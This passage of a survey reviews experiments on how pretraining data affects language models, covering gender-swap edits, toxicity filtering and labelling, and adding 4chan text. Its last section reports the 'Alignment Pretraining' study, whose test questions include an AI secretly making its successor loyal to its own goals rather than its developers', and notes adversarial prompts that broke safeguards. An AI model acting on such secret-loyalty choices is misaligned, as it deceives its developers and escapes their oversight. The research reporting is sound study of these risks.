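This is good evidence that the model absorbed what the novels were about. It is much weaker evidence of which attitudes the model absorbed, because a feature that responds to marriage may respond to both praise and mockery of it. Austen gives some of the most conventional opinions in her novels to characters she mocks. Mahran and Simbeck also had no matching model trained on novels by men, so the results can't be attributed to the novelists being women.

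### Later text in old corpora

A historical model's actual cutoff is the date of the newest text in its corpus, which can be later than intended because library dates are often wrong. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could give details of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM gave an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to a later volume of a long-running series that the catalogue had dated by the year the series began. The dating errors were larger in Liu's first attempt at a Chinese corpus. His program dated books by the first dynasty they mentioned, and it placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty.

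Luo and colleagues measured this leakage by asking several models about historical events. The instruction-tuned talkie gave informed answers about 0.9% of events after its cutoff, and the versions of TypewriterLM did so for 0.3% to 0.6%. These figures are low partly because the models have poor recall. Even for events before the cutoff, the rate was 53% for talkie and only about 20% for the tuned versions of TypewriterLM, so a model could have been trained on text about many later events and still fail the questions.

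Later values are harder to detect than later facts. An essay from the 1960s on women's work may contain no date and no modern words, so a filter that searches for either will miss it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss later social values, since finding them would require eliciting particular answers and judging them. Liu found later prefaces, editors' notes and a few whole books in his cleaned corpus, and none of his tests on the model would have revealed them.

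An experiment by Liu gives some idea of how much a small amount of later text can matter. He trained two smaller models on the same pre-1840 corpus, but gave one an extra 2.7% of text, mostly court records and books from after 1840. He then measured how well each predicted a history of the period, compared with a modern model. Events after 1840 were about 33% harder to predict than earlier ones for the model without the extra text, but only 16% harder for the model with it. The extra text removed about half of the gap, but it was concentrated on the subject being tested, so scattered leaks should have less effect. In Kocur's corpus, the known later text is less than 0.4% of the total.

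Later text that leaks into a historical corpus should make the model's views more modern. This could hide a difference between that model and one trained on modern text, but it is unlikely to create one. Leakage is therefore a bigger problem for someone who wants to know what people thought in 1913 than for someone asking whether the corpus affects the model.

### Whose views the old corpora contain

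Print is a more serious problem because it could create a difference. Yakura and colleagues point out that literate and well-connected people wrote most of what survives, and that everyday speech left little trace. Libraries narrowed the selection further. Harvard's collection supplies 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus, and one library in Kraków supplies about four fifths of Kocur's. Liu's corpus leans towards official histories, commentaries on the classics and religious texts, so the views on social rank in it are probably those of people near the top.

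This also affects talkie and its twin. The older corpus consists of published books, newspapers and legal records, and the newer one of web pages, which include much informal writing by ordinary people. If the twins gave different answers about women's work, the cause could be the ninety years between the corpora or the difference between print and the web. A third model, trained on modern books and newspapers, would help separate these two explanations.

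Evidence on the values of these historical models is still limited. The most systematic evidence comes from Yakura and colleagues' twelve items, chosen because people disagree about them, and the 32 texts that Kocur read. Researchers could run a proper survey with little new technology by putting several hundred questions to the base versions of talkie and its twin, in both old and modern wording, and having people check a good share of the answers. Ranke-4B would allow a further test because its versions have different cutoffs. If the model's views come from its training text, its answers on a subject such as votes for women should shift as the cutoff moves from 1913 to 1946.

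## Experiments that change how a corpus treats gender

Old and modern corpora differ in much more than how they portray women, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. A more direct test is to take a single corpus, edit how it treats gender, and train on the result. If nothing else changes, any effect larger than the normal variation between training runs must come from the edit.

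### Five ways to edit a sentence

Suppose again that a corpus has 1,000 sentences about engineers, 800 with "he" and 200 with "she". One of them is "The engineer said that he would phone his wife." The table shows what five kinds of edit do to that sentence and to the whole set.

| Edit | What happens to the sentence | "He" sentences | "She" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap gendered words | "The engineer said that she would phone her husband." | 200 | 800 |
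| Add swapped copies | Both versions appear | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delete stereotyped sentences | It goes if a classifier flags it | 800 at most | 200 at most |
| Delete mentions of men | It goes | 0 | 200 at most |
| Rewrite in gender-neutral language | "The engineer said that they would phone their spouse." | 0 | 0 |

Adding swapped copies is called counterfactual data augmentation. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for such edits, calls this version two-sided, and the version that replaces the originals one-sided. One-sided swapping can overcorrect, as Webster and colleagues found with BERT, because it turns an 80/20 split into a 20/80 split (see table).

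Another variant swaps the gendered words in a randomly chosen half of the documents, which gives roughly 500 sentences of each kind without making the corpus larger. Faber (2026), in *Mitigating gender bias in a Dutch language model*, explains that swapping the words throughout each chosen document helps keep the grammar intact, since a person who is "she" in one sentence doesn't become "he" in the next.

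All of these edits give up on matching labour statistics. Adding copies, for example, makes the text half female for engineers and nurses alike.

### Where the edits go wrong

Swapping gendered words depends on a list of word pairs, and many words have no exact partner. In an example from *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), "the guy programmed at his computer" becomes "the woman programmed at her computer". This changes the formality as well as the gender, because "woman" is more formal than "guy". Even pronouns need some grammatical analysis, because "her" becomes "his" in "her report" but "him" in "I met her".

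Word lists can also have gaps, so that a list without names turns "David finished his report" into "David finished her report". Webster and colleagues measured the effect of this gap by having BERT fill in blanks such as "Maria studied ___ at college" and counting the words it filled in more often for one gender. After counterfactual data augmentation, the average count per template fell from 1.0 to 0.1 when the subject was a gendered noun such as "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 when it was a name, because their list didn't cover names.

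They then replaced names beginning with A to M with randomly chosen ones. The count for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2. The count for names beginning with N to Z, which they hadn't edited, also fell, from 2.5 to 2.0. This suggests that an edit can weaken associations with gender in general, not only with the words on the list. But replacing each name with another of the same gender also cut the count for A to M names, from 3.9 to 2.5, so some of the benefit came from shuffling names.

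Swapping gendered words makes some true sentences false. "She was pregnant with her second child" becomes "He was pregnant with his second child", and a biography of Marie Curie becomes a biography of a man who never existed. A developer can exempt words such as "pregnant", but then has to decide which associations are facts and which are stereotypes. Replacing words can also make quotations inaccurate, as when "mankind" is changed to "humankind" in Neil Armstrong's "one giant leap for mankind".

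Swapping gendered words turns "Women are terrible drivers" into "Men are terrible drivers", which is still an insult, and the two-sided version of the method keeps both sentences in the corpus. Deleting stereotyped sentences avoids this, but a classifier may also flag "It is a myth that women are terrible drivers" and so remove criticism of the stereotype.

Swapping gendered words using a word list would require much more grammatical analysis in Spanish than in English. Derner and colleagues point out that every Spanish noun has a gender. The word for "car" is masculine, the word for "table" is feminine, and *la persona* is feminine even when the person is a man. A program therefore has to identify which words refer to people, swap them, and change the articles and adjectives to match.

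### Rewriting a corpus in neutral language

In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) rewrote a 250-million-token corpus of web pages, news and Wikipedia. A program replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and 91 gendered nouns with neutral ones. Bartl and Leavy used fixed rules because a neural rewriter often turned rare words and email addresses into nonsense.

One sentence in the corpus is about a fireman called Zachary, who avoids commitment because his parents had a troubled relationship. In the rewritten version he is a firefighter, though his name still marks him as male. The pronoun in "they are opposed to commitments" could now refer to his parents.

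Bartl and Leavy trained word vectors from scratch on both versions. On a test like the one by Caliskan and colleagues, the association of male names with careers and female names with family fell from 1.28 to 1.06, where zero means no association. The association of men and women with stereotyped professions fell from 0.97 to 0.76. The vectors' general quality hardly changed. A simple classifier could still sort strongly gendered words into male and female with 96% accuracy, down from 98%. Changing pronouns and a few dozen nouns leaves most other clues to gender in place.

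Replacing every "he" and "she" also leaves the program with no vectors for those words. That was acceptable for a small demonstration, but an assistant that couldn't write "she" wouldn't be very useful. Bartl and Leavy suggest replacing only some of the pronouns, or only those that refer to people in general.

### Changing the pronouns late in training

In 2023, *Pythia* tested a simpler edit on much larger models. For models of four sizes, it replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 21 billion tokens of pretraining, 7% of the total. Each model otherwise trained on the same text in the same order as the original model of its size, so the pronouns were the only planned difference.

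They tested the models with a multiple-choice version of WinoBias. One item describes a mover greeting a librarian and asks whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". A model that picks the stereotyped pronoun half the time counts as neutral. The edit made models of every size pick the stereotyped pronoun less often. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from picking it more than half the time to less than half.

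CrowS-Pairs gender scores also fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the patterns in their text more strongly, which would explain both the greater bias and the greater effect of the edit. The models remained about as good at predicting the last word of a passage.

The experiment is strong evidence that pronouns in the corpus affect a model's associations, but it doesn't show that the edit removed stereotypes. The researchers changed "he" to "she" without changing any "she" to "he", so the models may just have learned to prefer "her". If "her" is the stereotyped answer in about half the test items, a model that always picked "her" would score about 50% and look neutral. The reversal in the largest model is harder to explain by a general preference for "her".

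The edited text also came last, immediately before the tests, and further training on ordinary text could have undone some of the effect. Editing the last 21% of the text also reduced the measured bias of the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

### Adding new text instead

Derner and colleagues' 5,000-sentence experiment, described earlier, also worked in the opposite direction. Training on stories about men raised the share of male references in the models' own stories. In Valencian, Llama 3.1 went from 3.2 male references per female reference to 6.6. The stories were the main difference between the versions, so they almost certainly caused the change.

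Faber used real articles instead of generated stories. For a bachelor's thesis, she trained BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on 1.26 million words from the feminist magazine *LOVER*. She had the model complete sentences such as "___ is a dentist" for 500 occupations, and divided the probability of the likelier pronoun by that of the other. The average ratio fell from 110 to 2.7, and the number of occupations for which "he" was likelier fell from 491 to 317. Only 151 of the occupations appear in the magazine, so the training must also have affected some that the magazine never mentions.

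A small change to the sentence weakened the result. With "The ___ is a dentist", the average ratio between "man" and "woman" fell from 43 to 6.4, but "man" was still likelier for 493 occupations, the same number as before. Faber suggests that this wording is less natural and so less like the sentences in the magazine. The experiment also didn't compare the magazine with an ordinary one, so some of the improvement could come from its general style or subjects.

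An earlier Dutch study by Alexandra Nastas, which Faber discusses, suggests that swapping genders in the training text doesn't always help. Training BERTje on a collection of children's stories reduced its measured bias, but training on a gender-swapped version made no significant difference. The stories may already have been fairly balanced, or the swapping may have introduced grammatical errors.

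### A cheaper way to repeat pretraining

Most of these experiments further train a model on edited text after it has already learned from ordinary text. Editing the whole corpus and training a model on it from scratch is a cleaner test, but even BERT, which is tiny by current standards, takes over 500 GPU-hours (hours of computation on one graphics processor) to train. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) cut this to about 30 by using a BERT-like model and a corpus of 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. The corpus includes speech to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia, and it contains twice as many male words as female ones.

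Researchers copied every sentence that had a gendered term, swapped the gender in the copy, and added it to the corpus, which made the corpus 59% larger. The model trained on this corpus learned some aspects of language more slowly than a model trained on the original, but nearly caught up. Its bias, measured as the average of its CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, was clearly lower. Results were similar across four seeds.

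As a control, Trhlik and colleagues also trained a model on a corpus with the same number of extra sentences, but these were random duplicates. This model's language performance dropped by the same amount, but its bias fell only slightly. Most of the reduction in bias therefore came from balancing the genders rather than from repeating text.

Having another language model rewrite sentences with randomly changed references to gender and race lowered bias more than word swapping did, and slightly improved language performance. This may be because the model could vary the wording and handle more kinds of reference than a word list could.

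Trhlik and colleagues also tested whether toxic text contributes to bias. About 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful, and deleting them reduced bias more than deleting the same number of other sentences. Having Llama 3.3 rewrite them had surprisingly little effect, perhaps because its own biases came in with the new wording. (The next section covers filtering in more detail.)

### Side effects on other groups

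An edit that makes a model less biased about women could make it more biased about someone else. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, looked for such side effects in two small models, TinyBERT (14 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). They edited English Wikipedia in three ways:

- deleting sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotyping a group
- deleting every sentence that mentioned the group
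- swapping references to paired groups, such as men and women

The six groups were women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims. Zheng and colleagues either trained a model from scratch on the edited text or trained an existing model further on it. They call the further training "post-training", but it doesn't turn the model into an assistant. They used either all of the edited text or 5% of it, though GPT-2 failed to learn properly from scratch on 5%.

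Deleting stereotyped sentences moved the targeted group's StereoSet score closer to the neutral 50% in 41 of 42 comparisons. Many of the changes were tiny, though, and the test was likely to favour this method because StereoSet had also guided the choice of what to delete. Scores for the other groups moved away from 50% in about 80 of 210 comparisons.

Deleting stereotypes about men raised TinyBERT's score for women from 51.5% to 51.9% when the model was trained from scratch, and from 53.1% to 53.8% in further training. These changes could easily be chance, since they are well within the variation between Pythia models that differed only in their seed. The same deletion raised the score for Black people by 3.3 points in TinyBERT trained from scratch, which is harder to attribute to chance. The deletion lowered the score for women from 56.3% to 55.5% in GPT-2 trained from scratch.

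Zheng and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned women. The next table shows StereoSet scores before and after, using all of the edited text.

| Group | TinyBERT, from scratch | GPT-2, from scratch | TinyBERT, further training | GPT-2, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.5 → 47.8 | 56.3 → 49.7 | 53.1 → 49.7 | 61.1 → 60.6 |
| Men | 51.8 → 51.1 | 57.0 → 57.0 | 51.5 → 52.0 | 63.2 → 65.4 |
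| Black people | 53.2 → 49.5 | 55.6 → 54.5 | 54.7 → 54.5 | 55.2 → 55.2 |
| White people | 53.4 → 52.8 | 54.1 → 54.6 | 54.2 → 53.9 | 57.4 → 58.0 |
| Christians | 60.2 → 56.6 | 60.3 → 54.3 | 56.5 → 60.1 | 60.3 → 60.3 |
| Muslims | 64.3 → 59.4 | 56.0 → 57.3 | 61.0 → 60.8 | 65.0 → 63.7 |

The score for women fell every time, but a lower score isn't always an improvement. When TinyBERT was trained from scratch, its score fell below the neutral 50% and ended farther from it than it started. GPT-2's score of 49.7% is close to neutral, but a model that had learned almost nothing about women would also score about 50%.

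No other group's score moved consistently. The score for Christians fell in both models trained from scratch, rose in one given further training and stayed the same in the other. (The paper's discussion contradicts itself about TinyBERT trained from scratch, describing the score for Christians as both reduced and elevated. Its table shows a fall.)

The two benchmarks can also disagree about the same model. After Zheng and colleagues swapped references to men and women, GPT-2 trained from scratch had StereoSet scores closer to neutral for both. But its gender score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 51% to 40%, well past neutral. The swapping was one-sided, so the arithmetic about engineers predicts a reversal.

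It is hard to tell how many of the side effects are real. Zheng and colleagues used one seed for every run and, unlike Trhlik and colleagues, didn't try deleting the same number of random sentences. They also compared the TinyBERT models trained from scratch with the released TinyBERT, whose training may have differed in other ways. On CrowS-Pairs, the religion score was 47% for the released model but between 60% and 63% after they deleted stereotypes about any one of the six groups. The shift was almost the same whether they deleted stereotypes about women or Muslims, so it probably came from something else in the retraining.

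Still, many sentences that mention women also mention men or a religion, so deleting them changes what the model learns about those groups too. A developer who edits text about one group should therefore test the model on others.

### From small models to large ones

Editing training text can change a model's gender associations. Pronoun changes, gender-swapped copies of the text and added stories have all done so in models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Changing a model's score is much easier than making the model neutral, because one-sided edits often overshoot neutral and a model can look neutral on one test but skewed on another.

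Trhlik and colleagues argue that small models are a good guide to larger ones. They applied several existing methods for reducing bias to their small model and to BERT, and found a correlation of 0.98 between the two models' changes in bias and language performance. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because it is calculated using the weighting of the two changes that makes the models agree best, and they compared fewer than a dozen methods. All of those methods are applied to a model that has already been trained, so the correlation doesn't directly test edits to the pretraining corpus. BERT is also far smaller than a modern assistant, and Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising methods and then checking the results on larger ones.

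Limited evidence suggests that the main effect also occurs in larger models. In the Pythia experiment, it was stronger in the larger models, and Derner and colleagues changed the output of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using very little text. Zheng and colleagues also further trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Wikipedia text with mentions of women removed. The score for women fell from 70.7% to 66.3%, while the scores for Black people and Christians each rose by 1.3 points. Those two rises could be chance, because there was only one run.

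It is less clear that small models can predict the exact size of an effect or which other groups it will reach. TinyBERT and GPT-2 often disagreed about side effects even on the same edited text, and there is little reason to expect a much larger model to match either. The experiments measured associations and which people appear in stories, but they didn't test whether an edited corpus changes the stance an assistant takes when asked about women's work.

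Scale is another obstacle. If swapped copies enlarged Olmo 3's 5.9-trillion-token corpus by 59%, as they did the BabyLM corpus, they would add about 3.5 trillion tokens. Swapping half the documents instead of adding copies would avoid this increase, and editing only the midtraining text would take even less computation. The Pythia results suggest that such a late edit could work, but the Pythia researchers edited 7% of the training data, while midtraining was under 2% of Olmo 3's total. An assistant would also still go through post-training after the edit.

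## Experiments that filter out or add harmful text

Many developers filter their corpora for hateful text before training. Swapping words in a page of misogynist abuse would leave it harmful, so a developer might prefer to delete the page.

Even a good filter makes a lot of mistakes. Suppose that 1% of a million documents are hateful, and that a filter catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

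| | Hateful documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Deleted | 9,500 | 19,800 |
| Kept | 500 | 970,200 |

The hateful share falls from 1% to about 0.05%, but two-thirds of the deleted documents are harmless, because harmless documents outnumber hateful ones by 99 to 1. A stricter filter that caught 99% of the hateful documents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would leave only 100 hateful documents but delete 99,000 harmless ones. In a corpus of a billion documents, the original filter would leave 500,000 hateful ones.

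Losing a random 2% of the harmless text would hardly matter. Real filters, though, make more mistakes on some people's writing than on others'.

### Whose writing the filters remove

C4 is a widely used corpus of web pages from 2019. Its developers removed every page that contained a blocklisted word, such as "sex" or "porn". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 100,000 of the removed documents and found that only 31% belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation, some of which simply discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

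The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. A program trained on tweets guessed each document's dialect, and it may be less reliable on web pages.

The blocklist wasn't the main reason that C4 has so little African American English, however. That dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and judging by the removal rates, it made up only about 0.11% before filtering.

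A blocklist also misses hostility expressed in ordinary words, such as "Shouldn't you be in the kitchen?", and would delete harmless text, such as a page of advice on sexual health.

### What a model loses along with the toxic text

Classifiers that score whole documents are more accurate than word lists, but they still involve a trade-off. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used the Perspective API, which scores text for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on people's identity. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 made without its blocklist, each with a different toxicity cutoff, and measured how much toxic text each model wrote. They also fine-tuned the models on labelled examples and tested how well they recognised toxic text and answered questions.

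The table shows the change from a model trained on all the text.

| Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% (least toxic text removed) | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output, and moderate filters had only small downsides. The strictest filter lowered the recognition score from 84.2 to 75.6 on a set of deliberately difficult examples, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on an easier set. The difficult examples matter to a company that wants a model for content moderation, since simpler software can already catch the obvious ones.

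Longpre and colleagues note that the loss in question answering may come from training on less text. But removing the *least* toxic 8% improved both recognition and question answering, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

They also found that filtering for quality, which favours text resembling books and Wikipedia, increased toxic output. Books were both the most profane part of another corpus they examined and among the best written, which makes this result less surprising.

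### Labelling harmful text instead of deleting it

Another option is to keep the harmful text but label it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of every sentence, based on a toxicity classifier's score. They trained the model on all the text, then started generation with the "good" marker.

The filter from the start of this section shows why this could work. If a developer used it to label documents instead of deleting them, 970,700 would be marked "good", and 500 of those would be hateful. A model that matched these frequencies would write a hateful document after the "good" marker about 0.05% of the time, the same rate as if the developer had deleted everything marked "bad". But the model would also have learned from the 19,800 harmless documents wrongly marked "bad", and it would be able to recognize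 hateful text.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on text that a classifier had labelled for toxicity. The average toxicity score of the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering out toxic text also reduced toxicity a lot, but the filtered model was worse at predicting the last word of a passage. The model trained on labelled text was slightly better at this than a model with ordinary training. The same classifier scored the output, so the test could not detect kinds of toxicity that the classifier misses.

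Labelling from the start worked better than adding labels halfway through training or near the end. But the model still wasn't safe from deliberate attack. When another language model searched for prompts that would produce offensive replies, it kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds of the test.

Labels can also apply to individual tokens. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimates which tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic output, then suppresses their effect during training while still using the rest of the document. A model with 7.5 times fewer parameters than the one being trained can make these estimates, which reduces the computation needed.

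### Rewriting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to rewrite harmful documents as new text about the same subjects. One original was the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains lynching and racism.

They scored documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. After the same kind of safety fine-tuning, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared after a little more training on ordinary maths problems, which undid some of the safety fine-tuning. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this extra training. From the third row down, each mixture adds to the one above it.

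| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of documents scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags in harmful text | about 8% |

The warning tags work like Korbak's "bad" marker. While generating text, the system compares several continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to a tag. When Maini and colleagues added the tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of requests succeeded.

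Surprisingly, training on safe text alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but keeping only documents scored 0 also removed a lot of mildly sensitive material about history, medicine and crime, so exposure to harmful text wasn't the only difference between the models.

A follow-up gives their explanation some support. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained similar models, adding the rewritten text and refusals either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training on safe text only. They trained another model on safe text only throughout. With ordinary sampling, the safe-only model was the least safe before fine-tuning, and the models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest. When the system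 used the warning tags during generation, adding the rewritten text and refusals from the start worked best.

The model trained only on safe text also answered fewer trivia questions correctly, 6.0% compared with 12.7% for the model that had the rewritten text from the start. The models differed in how much rewritten text they were trained on and when, but safety didn't simply increase with the amount, so the timing probably matters too.

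*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on rewritten text produce much less toxic output. But rewriting can also weaken sarcasm and emotional force, so a bigoted villain in a novel might no longer sound bigoted.

### Adding posts from 4chan

If training on some harmful text helps a model avoid writing it, adding more might help further. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive content.

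Their reasoning starts with how a model stores concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a model's internal vectors, so that moving a vector one way makes the output more toxic and moving it the other way makes it less so. But a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept $P_i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

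$$\mathcal{E}_{P_i} = \max_{j \neq i}\,|v_{P_i}\cdot v_{P_j}|$$

Here $v_{P_i}$ is the concept's direction, a vector of length one. Entanglement is 0 when the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 when it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. If toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8, pushing a vector one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medicine, so the model might become politer but worse at discussing illness.

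Some overlap is unavoidable. If a model has $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, with $N$ greater than $M$, at least one concept must have an entanglement of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

or more. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model with 12 artificial concepts and four dimensions, for which this minimum is about 0.43. When some concepts were rare in the training data, they were more entangled than the others. Adding examples of them brought their entanglement down towards the average.

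Toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, so adding toxic text might give it a clearer direction in the model's internal representations. Li and colleagues tested this by training versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus between 0% and 25% 4chan text, with two models for each mixture.

In these larger models, they trained probes to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using the activity of each attention head, a component that carries information between words. They didn't measure entanglement. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. That difference is small, but the model with 4chan text also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, and those heads are the most useful for steering.

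Steering means shifting the activity of chosen attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. Li and colleagues compared it with prompting for respectful output, fine-tuning, and preference training. They scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen (statements about minority groups) and RealToxicityPrompts (unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic endings). The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text (lower is better). Each cell shows the result for the model trained only on C4, followed by the result for the model trained with 10% 4chan text.

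| Method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 → 8.2 | 20.4 → 14.3 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 → 37.6 | 28.0 → 25.8 | 2.68 → 2.71 |
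| Preference training | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 | 2.71 → 2.73 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but with every kind of correction it was the less toxic of the two. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 10% share of 4chan text. Larger shares made the steered models more toxic, though still less toxic than the clean one.

The table somewhat exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage, because the same strength of steering damaged its predictions more than the clean model's. A fairer comparison is between settings with similar losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model (loss 2.85) scored 8.2 on ToxiGen and 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the clean model with strong steering (loss 2.88) scored 19.8 and 13.3. The 4chan model's advantage is still large on ToxiGen, but it disappears on RealToxicityPrompts. The preference-training result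 is more convincing, since toxicity fell sharply on both tests and the loss hardly changed.

The 4chan text didn't noticeably harm general ability. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge was 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.1% with 10%. Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with prompts optimised to break them. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, but with only 200 prompts this difference could be due to chance.

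These results don't mean that developers should make 4chan a tenth of their corpus. The models were small, and Li and colleagues say that developers must find the right amount by experiment. Anyone who released the base model would also be releasing a more toxic model than usual, and users could skip the correction.

### Adding text about AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* varied the text about AI in the training corpus. The worry is that a model told to act as an AI assistant will behave like the AIs described in that text, many of which are science-fiction villains or examples in papers about deceptive machines.

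The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they deleted documents that discussed AI or described non-human intelligences negatively, about 9% of the pretraining corpus, and repeated other documents to make up the difference. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either badly or well.

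The researchers tested the models with 4,174 two-choice questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from sources on AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the new system loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with thousands of documents for each. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook chapters, and the researchers wrote no documents for them so they could test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

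The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned choice before and after identical post-training. The figures after post-training are for models that the prompt described as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, main | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
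| Removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on the held-out questions and persisted after post-training. Removing text about AI helped, but much less.

The first and third rows are hard to interpret because a model that always picked the first option, whatever its content, would score 50%. Every question appeared with its options in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text was the most inclined to favour one position, so its 45% may partly reflect where the options appeared rather than what they said. For the same reason, 51% isn't strong evidence that adding bad examples made a model favour the misaligned choice. Models trained on the bad examples only near the end of pretraining provide better evidence, since they picked the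 misaligned choice 67% to 74% of the time on the main questions, well above chance.

After post-training, the model that saw bad examples throughout was better than the one that saw ordinary text, which resembles Li and colleagues' result. But models that saw the bad examples only near the end were still worse than the ordinary model after post-training (42% or 43%, compared with 34%). The researchers don't have a clear explanation.

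Good examples were effective even when added late. Adding them during the final billion tokens of training reduced misaligned choices to 1% in the base model and 9% after post-training. Developers could therefore improve an existing model without repeating all of pretraining.

General ability fell moderately. The average over seven tests dropped from 0.49 to 0.45 with good examples throughout pretraining, and to 0.47 when they came late. Some individual scores fell further, such as from 0.85 to 0.74 on a set of easy science questions. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the researchers trained only one of each and couldn't measure how much of the drop was due to chance.

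Stories with a kindly AI companion, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, worked much less well than documents describing how an AI handled the kind of dilemma in the test. This suggests that the models learned what AIs do in certain situations more than they acquired a good character. A multiple-choice test also can't show what a model would do if it had real power over its successor.

Later work has had mixed results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes studies in which similar documents improved behaviour on new tasks, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. In other studies, the effects were weaker when the model was under active pressure, or depended on details of the training.

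### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering made models less toxic, and *Alignment Pretraining* reported that it made them less misaligned, but Maini and colleagues found that it made them easier to misuse. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Filtering changes what a model tends to write by default. To refuse a harmful request, a model must also recognise it as harmful, and a model that has seen little harmful text may be worse at that.

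There is a similar explanation for why good examples worked best in one experiment while bad data helped in another. The good documents about AI often describe a system that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so the model learns about the harm and the right response together. Maini and colleagues' rewritten documents do much the same. Li and colleagues added only raw 4chan posts and left the model to learn the right response in later training. They didn't compare the posts with, say, essays criticising them, so their results show that toxic text can help but not that it is the best thing to add.

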